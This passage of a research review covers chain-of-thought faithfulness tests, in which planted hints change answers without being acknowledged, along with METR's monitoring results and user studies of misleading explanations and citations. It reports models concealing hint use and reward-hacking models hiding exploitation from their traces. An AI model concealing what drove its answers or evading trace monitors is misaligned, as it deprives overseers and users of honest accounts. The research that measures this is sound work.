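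A justification written after the answer isn't necessarily unfaithful, because it may happen to describe correctly how the model reached that answer. A tester can check by changing the factor cited as decisive and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Position* (2026) describes this test for reasoning written before the answer, but it works equally well for later justifications. Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and its justification is that the applicant's monthly income was below $3,000. The tester submits the same application with an income of $3,100. If the model still rejects it, income was not the deciding factor. In an example from Martens and colleagues, the explanation cites the applicant's stable employment, which the model doesn't use at all, so changing the employment record would never change the decision.

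An explanation can pass this test and still omit an important reason for the decision. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The bank doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Its explanation is true, and an auditor could confirm it by changing those three figures. But the auditor would find the other reason only by thinking to change the applicant's gender.

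### Reasoning traces written before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. The model generates the answer with the trace as part of its input, so the trace can influence the answer, unlike a justification written afterward.

This can lead people to read the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

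But the user's prompt is also part of the input, so the model can take the answer directly from the prompt, regardless of what the trace contains. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a shortcut. It describes a typical failure in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer, but the trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

The planted-hint test looks for this failure. It avoids the problem of the hidden loan criterion because the researchers add the influence themselves and know what to look for. It has four steps:

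1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The score is a fraction:

(switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

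Suppose researchers ask 200 questions, the hint changes 40 answers, and the traces for 10 of those 40 acknowledge it. The score is 10/40, or 25%. The other 160 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected their answers.

Some of the 40 cases may not belong in the denominator either. A model that can't solve a question may guess both times and pick the hinted option by chance the second time. If that happened in 15 of the 40 cases, the hint had no influence to acknowledge in those 15, and the score should have been 10/25, or 40%.

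The test measures only whether a trace reveals one known influence. A trace can pass it and still be unfaithful about everything else.

### How often traces acknowledge a hint

An explanation can omit something that influenced the answer. This idea goes back to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, which found that biasing features in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, could change a model's answers without appearing in its chain of thought. The best-known test of reasoning models is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, who added six types of hint to questions from two standard benchmarks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out these hints tended to be longer than those that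 acknowledged them, so a long trace was no sign of openness. In a separate experiment, models trained to exploit hints for rewards acknowledged doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test in early 2026 on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six types of hint. The main analysis covers the five types that consist of added text. These hints changed 10,276 answers, about a third of the total, and a judge (Claude Sonnet 4) found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to the number of parameters a model used.

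These scores are much higher than Anthropic's, but they are weak evidence that newer models are more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 was in both tests, and its score rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and updates to the model may account for the difference.

The judging method alone can make a large difference to measured faithfulness. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 traces in several ways. The lenient method counted a trace as faithful if it contained a telltale phrase such as "the professor suggested", and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. In the strict method, the Claude judge decided whether the model used the hint as a reason for its answer.

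| What the hint claims | Lenient method | Strict method |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is C | 97% | 54% |
| The model itself chose C in an earlier conversation | 69% | 36% |
| Data attached to the question gives C as the answer | 60% | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 81% | 78% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed C | 88% | 79% |
| All five hints together | 83% | 70% |

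The lenient and strict methods differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. A trace may mention the opinion, work through the question and arrive at the professor's answer without presenting the opinion as a reason. The lenient method counts such a trace as faithful, and the strict one doesn't. Both methods are defensible, since the lenient figure is closer to how often a reader would learn that there was a hint, and the strict figure is closer to how often a reader would learn that the hint decided the answer.

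The choice of method also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the lenient method and seventh under the strict one, so a claim that one model is more faithful than another may depend on who or what judged them.

Users who read only the final answer see much less than these figures suggest. Young searched the traces and the final answers separately for words such as "professor" and "grader". On average, about 87.5% of the traces contained them, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognized, but a keyword count can't show that, because a final answer is usually a short summary and may leave out the hint along with most of the reasoning.

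*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models gave the hinted answer in 80%, 74% and 85% of cases respectively, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of the cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. If a doctor mentions a mistaken diagnosis in a question, the model may well repeat it and give medical reasons for it, without saying that it came from the doctor.

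Models' explanations may also mention bad influences more often than good ones. According to Young, a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles found that the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time. An unmentioned helpful hint does no harm to someone who only wants the solution to the puzzle, but it would mislead someone trying to find out whether the model can solve such puzzles unaided.

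### Incomplete traces can still be useful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's answer depends on an enormous number of small calculations, and a few paragraphs of text must leave most of them out. A trace that omits the hint may still describe other things that affected the answer.

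To support this, they ran the hint test on three small models. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces failed. They then replaced each failed trace with three dots and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the traces behind those answers had contributed something. Even in that setting, the other 40% of answers stayed the same without the trace.

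They also swapped traces between prompts to measure how much the hint influences the answer through the trace. Let *x* be the question without the hint, *c* the trace the model writes for it, and *c*<sub>h</sub> a trace the model writes when it sees the hint but doesn't mention it. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer given question *x* and trace *c*. The influence through the trace is the average of *p*(*x*, *c*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*(*x*, *c*). For example, if the hinted answer has a probability of 20% with the ordinary trace and 50% with the trace from the hinted prompt, the trace has raised it by 30 percentage points, although neither the question nor the trace mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this average was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions.

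The result shows that these traces do influence the model's answers, but they can still mislead a reader. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for C, and the argument then leads it to answer C. The trace helped produce the answer, but the reader never learns why the model argued for C. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* allows for this case by treating the two properties separately. An answer can depend on a trace even if the trace leaves out something important in the prompt.

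Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model often mentions the hint if it gets enough attempts. When they sampled many traces per question, the chance that at least one of 16 acknowledged the professor rose to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take this as a sign that the single traces were merely incomplete.

A figure like this can be high even if models rarely mention the hint. If each trace has a one in ten chance of acknowledging it, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 81%. But a user normally sees only one trace, which still has a 10% chance of acknowledging the hint. The researchers reply that repeated attempts hardly helped with some other hints, such as an answer hidden in the question's data, which they see as evidence against luck. But repeated attempts would also hardly help if the chance of mentioning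 those hints was close to zero each time.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) gives stronger evidence that incomplete traces are useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suspected that models leave out hints mainly when the hints are too simple to need written reasoning. For example, a model can use the hint "the answer is C" directly, and writing about it wouldn't help the model answer.

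METR therefore gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths questions they couldn't solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so lucky guesses were very unlikely. One clue gave the answer as the length of a line of Latin-looking text plus 4,002. METR also relaxed the standard, so that a reasoning trace passed if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, and then add 7. The dream is made up, but the trace passes because it shows the arithmetic leading to 23.

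In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three traces that plausibly hid what the model was doing. A separate model, which saw the question and the trace but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions reached without one. It did about as well on the simplest clues, even though traces often didn't mention them.

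These figures are impressive for monitoring a model for complicated misbehaviour, METR's main concern, but they may not carry over to ordinary questions. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The questions were also too hard for the models, so a trace that reached the right number without a proper solution was already suspicious.

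The Olympic question is easy, and the user's hint, "I'm fairly sure it has", is simple. Even so, the trace may not show whether the hint decided the answer, because a model can write a complete and correct count of the Games either way. The user can still check the count. To find out whether the hint mattered, an auditor would have to ask the question again with "I'm fairly sure it hasn't" and see whether the answer changes.

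## What do people do when an explanation is wrong?

A wrong explanation can lead someone to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. It can also teach them something false that they still believe when they no longer have the AI's help. Evidence on these harms is fairly recent because most earlier experiments on AI advice varied whether the answer was right, but not whether the explanation was.

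### Birds and buildings

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds in photos. Participants first chose a species on their own, then saw an AI system's answer with an explanation and chose again, so the researchers could tell who changed their answer and in which direction. Some participants read written explanations and others saw photos of similar birds. Everyone saw both correct and incorrect explanations.

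The paper calls explanations imperfect if they don't fit the AI's prediction. Baer and colleagues describe the incorrect ones in the experiment as deliberately incorrect or misleading and inconsistent with what the participant was looking at. Suppose a photo shows a crow, and the explanation mentions a wedge-shaped tail, typical of a raven. If the AI answers "crow", the explanation fits neither the photo nor the answer. If it answers "raven", the explanation fits the answer but not the photo, so only the second description applies.

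Baer and colleagues report that incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts. An experienced birdwatcher can see that the tail is the wrong shape, while a beginner may not know to check it. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites a finding that experts were more easily misled when a wrong answer came with correct examples.

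In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) studied what people learn from wrong explanations. Participants classified buildings by architectural style with the help of an AI system and its written explanations. As in the bird study, the researchers tested only correct explanations and deliberately misleading ones. The misleading explanations lowered the joint performance of people and AI. Participants were also worse at the task when they later did it alone, as Baer and colleagues report. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect and found that it damaged people's reasoning and procedural knowledge (knowledge of how to do a task).

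For example, suppose an AI system correctly labels a church as Gothic but says its round arches show this. Round arches are typical of Romanesque churches, and Gothic ones usually have pointed arches. A user who accepts the answer gets this church right, so a test of their accuracy with the AI would show no harm. But they may then misclassify many other churches by applying the same rule on their own.

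Baer and colleagues object that studies like these measure how well people do with the AI's help, so a drop in accuracy may reflect a loss of trust rather than a misunderstanding. This objection is reasonable for the bird study, but it applies less to the finding about people working alone, since they no longer had an AI system to distrust.

### Partly wrong explanations

Real explanations are often only partly wrong, so in a 2026 experiment with 200 people, Baer and colleagues varied how correct the explanations were. Participants saw a wavy line and had to predict whether an AI system would label it A or B. Each line contained a short stretch with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), among random bumps of about the same size. A coloured highlight supposedly marked the stretch the AI had based its label on. Participants still had to see whether the line went up or down there to predict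 the label.

The researchers made the explanations less correct by sliding the highlight sideways, so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that mattered, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's label after each prediction, and then predicted the labels for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would get 50% of the predictions right.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
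|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

An explanation that was 70% correct was therefore hardly better than a coin toss. Reducing correctness from 100% to 70% had a clear effect, but the result for 85% was inconclusive, and going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. One possible reason for the sharp drop is that a highlight that cuts off part of a peak may seem to mark a slope, which is unrelated to the label.

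With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, while many others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. In the two groups with the least correct highlights, nobody got more than 75% right. Poor highlights seem to have prevented some people from working out the rule at all.

Participants often failed to notice this. In the 70% group, 40% said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct highlights. Most people in the 70% group also described a pattern that wasn't the real one, such as a general trend in the line. But so did 31 of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlights, so the poor highlights can't fully explain these false beliefs.

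The experiment tested whether people understood the AI, not whether they accepted its answers. It also had no group without highlights, so we can't tell whether the bad highlights misled people or were merely useless. Because the simulated AI was always right, any explanation faithful to the AI was also accurate about the task.

### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a wrong answer misleads people more when it comes with a false explanation. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only "this is true" or "this is false", and the rest also saw a reason.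 Roughly half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong, and each reason supported the verdict it came with.

The researchers used GPT-3, an early language model, to generate the reasons and kept only the best ones. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that the headline was true because the organisation had announced a bus tour for its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign.

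Wrong AI verdicts raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more when the verdicts came with explanations. Both effects count as overreliance, because in each case people accepted the AI's wrong answer. People who did well on a test of careful thinking weren't necessarily protected.

Danry and colleagues also found deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones. This is harder to interpret if persuasion means how far a rating moved, because someone who already rates a false headline at 2 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. The researchers also mislabelled one of the paper's examples, treating "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. One such mistake among the study's 28 trivia statements wouldn't change the results much, but it raises doubts about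 how carefully the researchers checked the rest.

In a newer experiment, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026, *When AI Persuades*) measured how much people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations. They gave 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law, along with an AI's answers, of which 10 were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote explanations for all the answers, some with citations and statistics, others with a mathematical proof or a flattering tone. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on.

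Participants said they based their judgment on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In these cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. People trusted wrong answers most when the explanation read as if an expert had written it, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones.

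The claim in the paper's abstract that trust was "nearly identical" for the two kinds of explanation is true only of cases in which people said they relied on the explanation. People who spot a wrong answer because they know the subject will probably say they relied on their own knowledge, which excludes them from that comparison. Among those who said they relied on their own knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 4.5 for wrong answers and 4.9 for right ones. This gap is still small, but it is several times larger than the one in the headline result. The study also measured only self-reported trust, and 4.5 is not far above the middle of the scale.

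In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance directly. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. An AI system gave its own verdict, which was right 80% of the time, and explained it with a written argument, highlighted phrases in the tutor's message, or both.

| What participants saw | Tutors who made the AI's mistake | Others who made the AI's mistake |
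|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict and highlighted phrases | 65% | 79% |
| Verdict and written argument | 75% | 80% |
| Verdict and both explanations | 72% | 84% |

The figures are the average share of the AI's wrong verdicts on which participants reached the same wrong conclusion. In the first row, people made over half of these mistakes without any AI, so agreeing with a wrong verdict doesn't always mean relying on it. Written arguments increased overreliance, while highlighting had no significant effect. Neither kind significantly changed overall accuracy, because written arguments also made people less likely to reject right verdicts.

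Even an explanation that people like can make them worse at judging AI answers. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people judged AI answers to questions about a short text. Some saw words highlighted by people or software, some saw written explanations, and others saw no explanation. People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations tended to do worse. The highlighting method rated least helpful produced the best scores, and people who saw no explanation did better than people who saw any of several common types.

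These results suggest a risk, but the differences in scores between the groups weren't statistically significant. The AI was also wrong half the time by design, which favored participants who distrusted it. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the most trusting participants might well have scored highest.

### Right answers with bad explanations

Martens and colleagues warn that unfaithful or overly complex explanations may also lead users to doubt AI outputs that would have helped them. Some studies have found that nonsensical explanations reduce trust, but Baer and colleagues also list several in which incorrect explanations increased it.

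People may be forgiving when an explanation is wrong. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier image-labelling study in which most participants who saw a right answer with a flawed explanation tried to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubting the answer. Flawed visual cues were more persuasive than errors in the text, and people became more suspicious when the visual cues and the text conflicted.

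Users who forgive a flawed explanation can still accept a correct answer, but they may also learn the explanation's error. In the church example, a user who notices that round arches are wrong for a Gothic building might reject a correct answer, but wouldn't learn a false rule. A user who assumes the AI is right about the arches gets the answer right, but may apply the false rule to the next church. A study that counts only accepted and rejected answers would score the second user as a success.

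### Why explanations often fail to help

Explanations often do little to improve people's decisions, even when researchers haven't planted errors in them. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people working alone, with an AI's prediction, and with both a prediction and an explanation. The predictions tended to improve accuracy, but the study found no conclusive evidence that the explanations did. Pafla and colleagues cite a later review that reached a similar conclusion, although it found only nine suitable studies among hundreds.

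There are two main accounts of why this happens, and each concerns a term in the earlier calculation of when an answer is worth checking. One is about *p*, how likely the user thinks the answer is to be right, and the other is about *c*, the effort of checking it.

On one account, people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. The explanation raises *p* whether or not it is any good, so people check less. In support, researchers have found that "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information, can increase trust. Danry and colleagues also cite evidence that people often don't think about an explanation's content unless something forces them to.

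Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation helps people beat both the AI and their own unaided performance only if it lowers *c* by letting them verify the answer. A path drawn through a maze does this, but many common explanations don't. If a bank's system predicts that an applicant will repay a loan and highlights her income, a loan officer can confirm the income but not that she will repay.

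In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

This is difficult to explain if people simply respond to the presence of an explanation, since the easy mazes had one too. It fits the verifiability account well, because tracing a path saves a lot of work in a hard maze and very little in an easy one. The effect of money also suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. But a maze is an ideal case for verification because everything needed to check the path is on the screen, which is rarely true of a medical diagnosis or a claim about history.

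Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, found a similar benefit with ordinary photos. Their system labelled a picture by comparing it with pictures it already had, and its explanation marked up to five pairs of matching patches, such as the heads of two birds. Users could judge for themselves whether the patches matched. These explanations helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than any other method in the study, including one that showed only a label and a confidence score.

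The result is encouraging, but the participants were unusually careful. They had to get every question right in a practice round, and the researchers removed low scorers on the ImageNet task afterwards. The methods also came from different AI systems and used different samples of photos, so some systems' mistakes may have been easier to spot. Examples don't always help, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* warns that good ones can make people overconfident in wrong answers. Marking which parts match may help because it gives people something specific to check.

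The verifiability account also helps explain the results for tutors' praise. People spent about 6 or 7 seconds on each message when they saw only the AI's verdict, and roughly 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw an explanation. The explanation gave them more to read, but they still had to decide for themselves whether the praise was effective.

The study by Pafla and colleagues may not be a problem for this account, even though highlighting the relevant words in a text should make an answer easier to verify. The participants already had a text that contained the answer, so the highlights may have saved them little work, which would make the task more like an easy maze than a hard one.

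An experiment on used-car prices provides evidence for both accounts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the prices in 16 car adverts were reasonable. All participants saw an AI system's overall verdict on each advert, which was right for 12 of the 16. Some also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photos alone and on the specifications alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations.

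| What participants saw | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Across both versions of the display, explanations raised the acceptance of right verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong verdicts rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, which could easily be chance. Explanations slightly improved people's decisions by reducing underreliance, but there was no sign that they helped anyone catch mistakes. All four groups would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have given them 75% accuracy.

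People got no better at spotting errors when the explanation didn't let them verify the verdict, as the verifiability account would predict. An explanation might point to a car's low mileage or clean paintwork. Participants could confirm both in the advert, but neither shows what similar cars sell for.

The separate verdicts provide better evidence that people respond to reassuring signs. The researchers chose the adverts so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the overall verdict more likely to be right. Yet when the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right overall verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0%, and of wrong ones from 62.5% to 75.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference to acceptance.

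The participants' reaction was reasonable. In everyday life, two sources that agree are usually more convincing than one, and the participants had no way of knowing that agreement was uninformative here. Both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

The two accounts are compatible because an explanation can make people more confident in an answer and also make the answer easier to check. Its overall effect depends on which influence is stronger. In the maze and photo studies, people could use the explanation to test the answer, but the car explanations gave them reasons to believe a verdict without a good way to test it.

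This may also explain why people catch some faulty explanations and not others. Danry and colleagues found that participants gave less credence to explanations whose conclusion didn't follow from the reasons. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers in particular. Readers can spot errors like these without looking anything up. They can see, for instance, that a bus tour for one campaign doesn't prove that an organisation announced an event with a different name, but they would have to check another source to find out whether the bus tour took place.

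## What do people do when a citation is wrong?

Users can read a wrong explanation on the screen, but they often have to open a link to find the error in a citation. A wrong citation can therefore mislead people who never see the error.

A link can make a wrong answer look well founded to users who don't open it, and those who skim the page may think it confirms the answer because it covers the same topic. Users may also not search for themselves because the search seems to have been done already. A dead link may lead them to reject a correct answer. A student who copies a wrong reference into an essay passes it on to readers who don't know it came from an AI.

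Some evidence supports each of these effects, but its strength varies a lot. It also has to be weighed against good evidence that sound citations help.

### An experiment with sound sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with a response from a fictitious AI system called Theta. The response included an explanation, three sources, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

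| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Confidence is how sure participants were of their own final answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

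Sources reduced overreliance by ten percentage points when there was no explanation and by about six when there was one. They also seemed to raise acceptance of right answers, although that increase wasn't statistically significant on its own. Explanations raised acceptance of Theta's answers, right or wrong, except for three self-contradictory explanations of wrong answers. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

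Half of Theta's answers were right, so people's overall accuracy is the average of their accuracy on right and wrong answers. It was 44.5% with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. Sources helped more than explanations here, but even with sources people did only slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Sources made participants more confident even when Theta was wrong. Some participants were right to be confident, because they had used the sources to reject the answer. But 68.2% of participants in that condition accepted the wrong answer, so much of the confidence was probably unjustified.

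Sources also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 47.1% when the answer came with sources. Participants couldn't search for themselves, so this is the closest the experiment comes to showing that a citation can replace further research. To measure that directly, researchers have to let people search and track what they do. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment that logs whether participants follow the AI's links and whether they run their own searches.

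### Who opened the sources

Most of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants never opened a source. Each saw four responses with sources, but 189 clicked on none, and only 45 clicked on at least one source in every response.

| | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources shown but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

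People who opened a source gave better answers, especially when Theta was wrong, though they still accepted 63% of its wrong answers. They chose for themselves whether to click, so they may also have been more careful in other ways.

That is a high figure for sources that were real and relevant. One possible reason is that users had to hunt for the relevant fact, even on accurate pages. Another is how the researchers found the sources. For each wrong answer, they asked Perplexity why it was correct and kept three of the links it returned. The pages tended to be accurate, but the search may have favoured ones that seemed to fit the wrong answer.

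When the AI's answer was wrong, people who had sources but didn't open them did slightly better than people who had none, though the people and questions may differ between the two groups. This comparison shows no sign that unopened links led people towards wrong answers, even though sources raised their confidence.

The experiment included no faulty sources, so it didn't measure their effect. Kim and colleagues write that junk or broken links would presumably not help, and might even hurt by making the response look more trustworthy. That seems likely, because much of the benefit of a sound source comes from reading it, while the reassurance of seeing a link doesn't depend on what it leads to.

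In a smaller study by the same team, which included the Olympic question used in this report, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question involved putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the amount on each square after that. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant believed its answer until they checked the sources. Across the study, people reached a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given them a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. In another four cases, they checked sources and still accepted a wrong answer.

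### Random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested citations unrelated to the answer. Their 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations.

The citations were either valid or random. For the valid ones, the researchers searched Google for the answer and attached the top results. These pages were probably on topic, but nobody checked whether they supported the answer. The random ones were web addresses that belonged to other participants' questions. Both kinds appeared as small numbers after the answer, and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see its address.

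Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance.

The evidence that citations increased trust even when they were random is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the main analysis, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Trust was therefore 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, a difference the researchers didn't test. Each of the two effects has a standard error of about 0.09, so the 0.13-point difference could well be due to chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the published code treats the ten ratings from each person as if they came from ten different people.

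The only direct comparison between random citations and no citations includes only random citations that participants had checked. On average, participants trusted answers with these citations slightly less (7.55) than answers without citations (7.73), but the difference wasn't significant.

It is also unclear why random citations lowered trust by 0.27 points, because they looked exactly like valid ones until participants moved the mouse over them, which they did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). If the whole drop came from a tenth of the answers, trust in those answers would have had to fall by almost three points. But trust in the checked answers with random citations was only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Checking a random citation also didn't make participants trust later answers less.

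Most of the drop must therefore have another cause. It may well be chance, since the groups compared had only 87 and 110 people. If so, random citations that nobody checked probably raised trust about as much as valid ones. This is plausible, because the two look the same to a reader who doesn't check them, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people check when they are already doubtful, which fits a theory that trusting someone means no longer monitoring them. But participants rated each answer after they had the chance to check it, so what they found may also have lowered their trust, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

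### One bad link among several

In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people in the United States responses from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each response was, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Everyone saw the same response text, but one group of 785 people also saw clickable references.

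References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the response with a friend by 0.12. Both effects were statistically significant but very small. The increase in trust was significant for only three of the nine questions.

For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also made a second version of the response, replacing one reference with a bad one. Each person in the references group saw three responses with a bad reference and four without. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for responses with a bad reference, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken".

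Each response had only one bad link and the others still worked, so the result doesn't show how people react when all the references are faulty. The bad link was broken in five of the responses and irrelevant in the other two. The estimate for irrelevant links is so imprecise that their true effect could be larger than the entire benefit of having references. Since the text never changed, the experiment measured trust in the response, not whether people accepted a wrong answer, and trusting a correct answer isn't a mistake just because one of its links is dead.

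The bad links may have made so little difference because few people tried them. People in the references group made about one extra click for every three responses, counting clicks anywhere on the page. They also spent about six seconds longer on each response.

### How often people check

The click rates in these studies vary widely, partly because the studies count different things.

| Study | What counted as a check | How often it happened |
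|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, interviews | Looking at the sources | 64% of cases with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | Clicking on a source | 26% of responses with sources |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* | Clicking on a reference | About 12% on ChatGPT, the highest of any platform tested |

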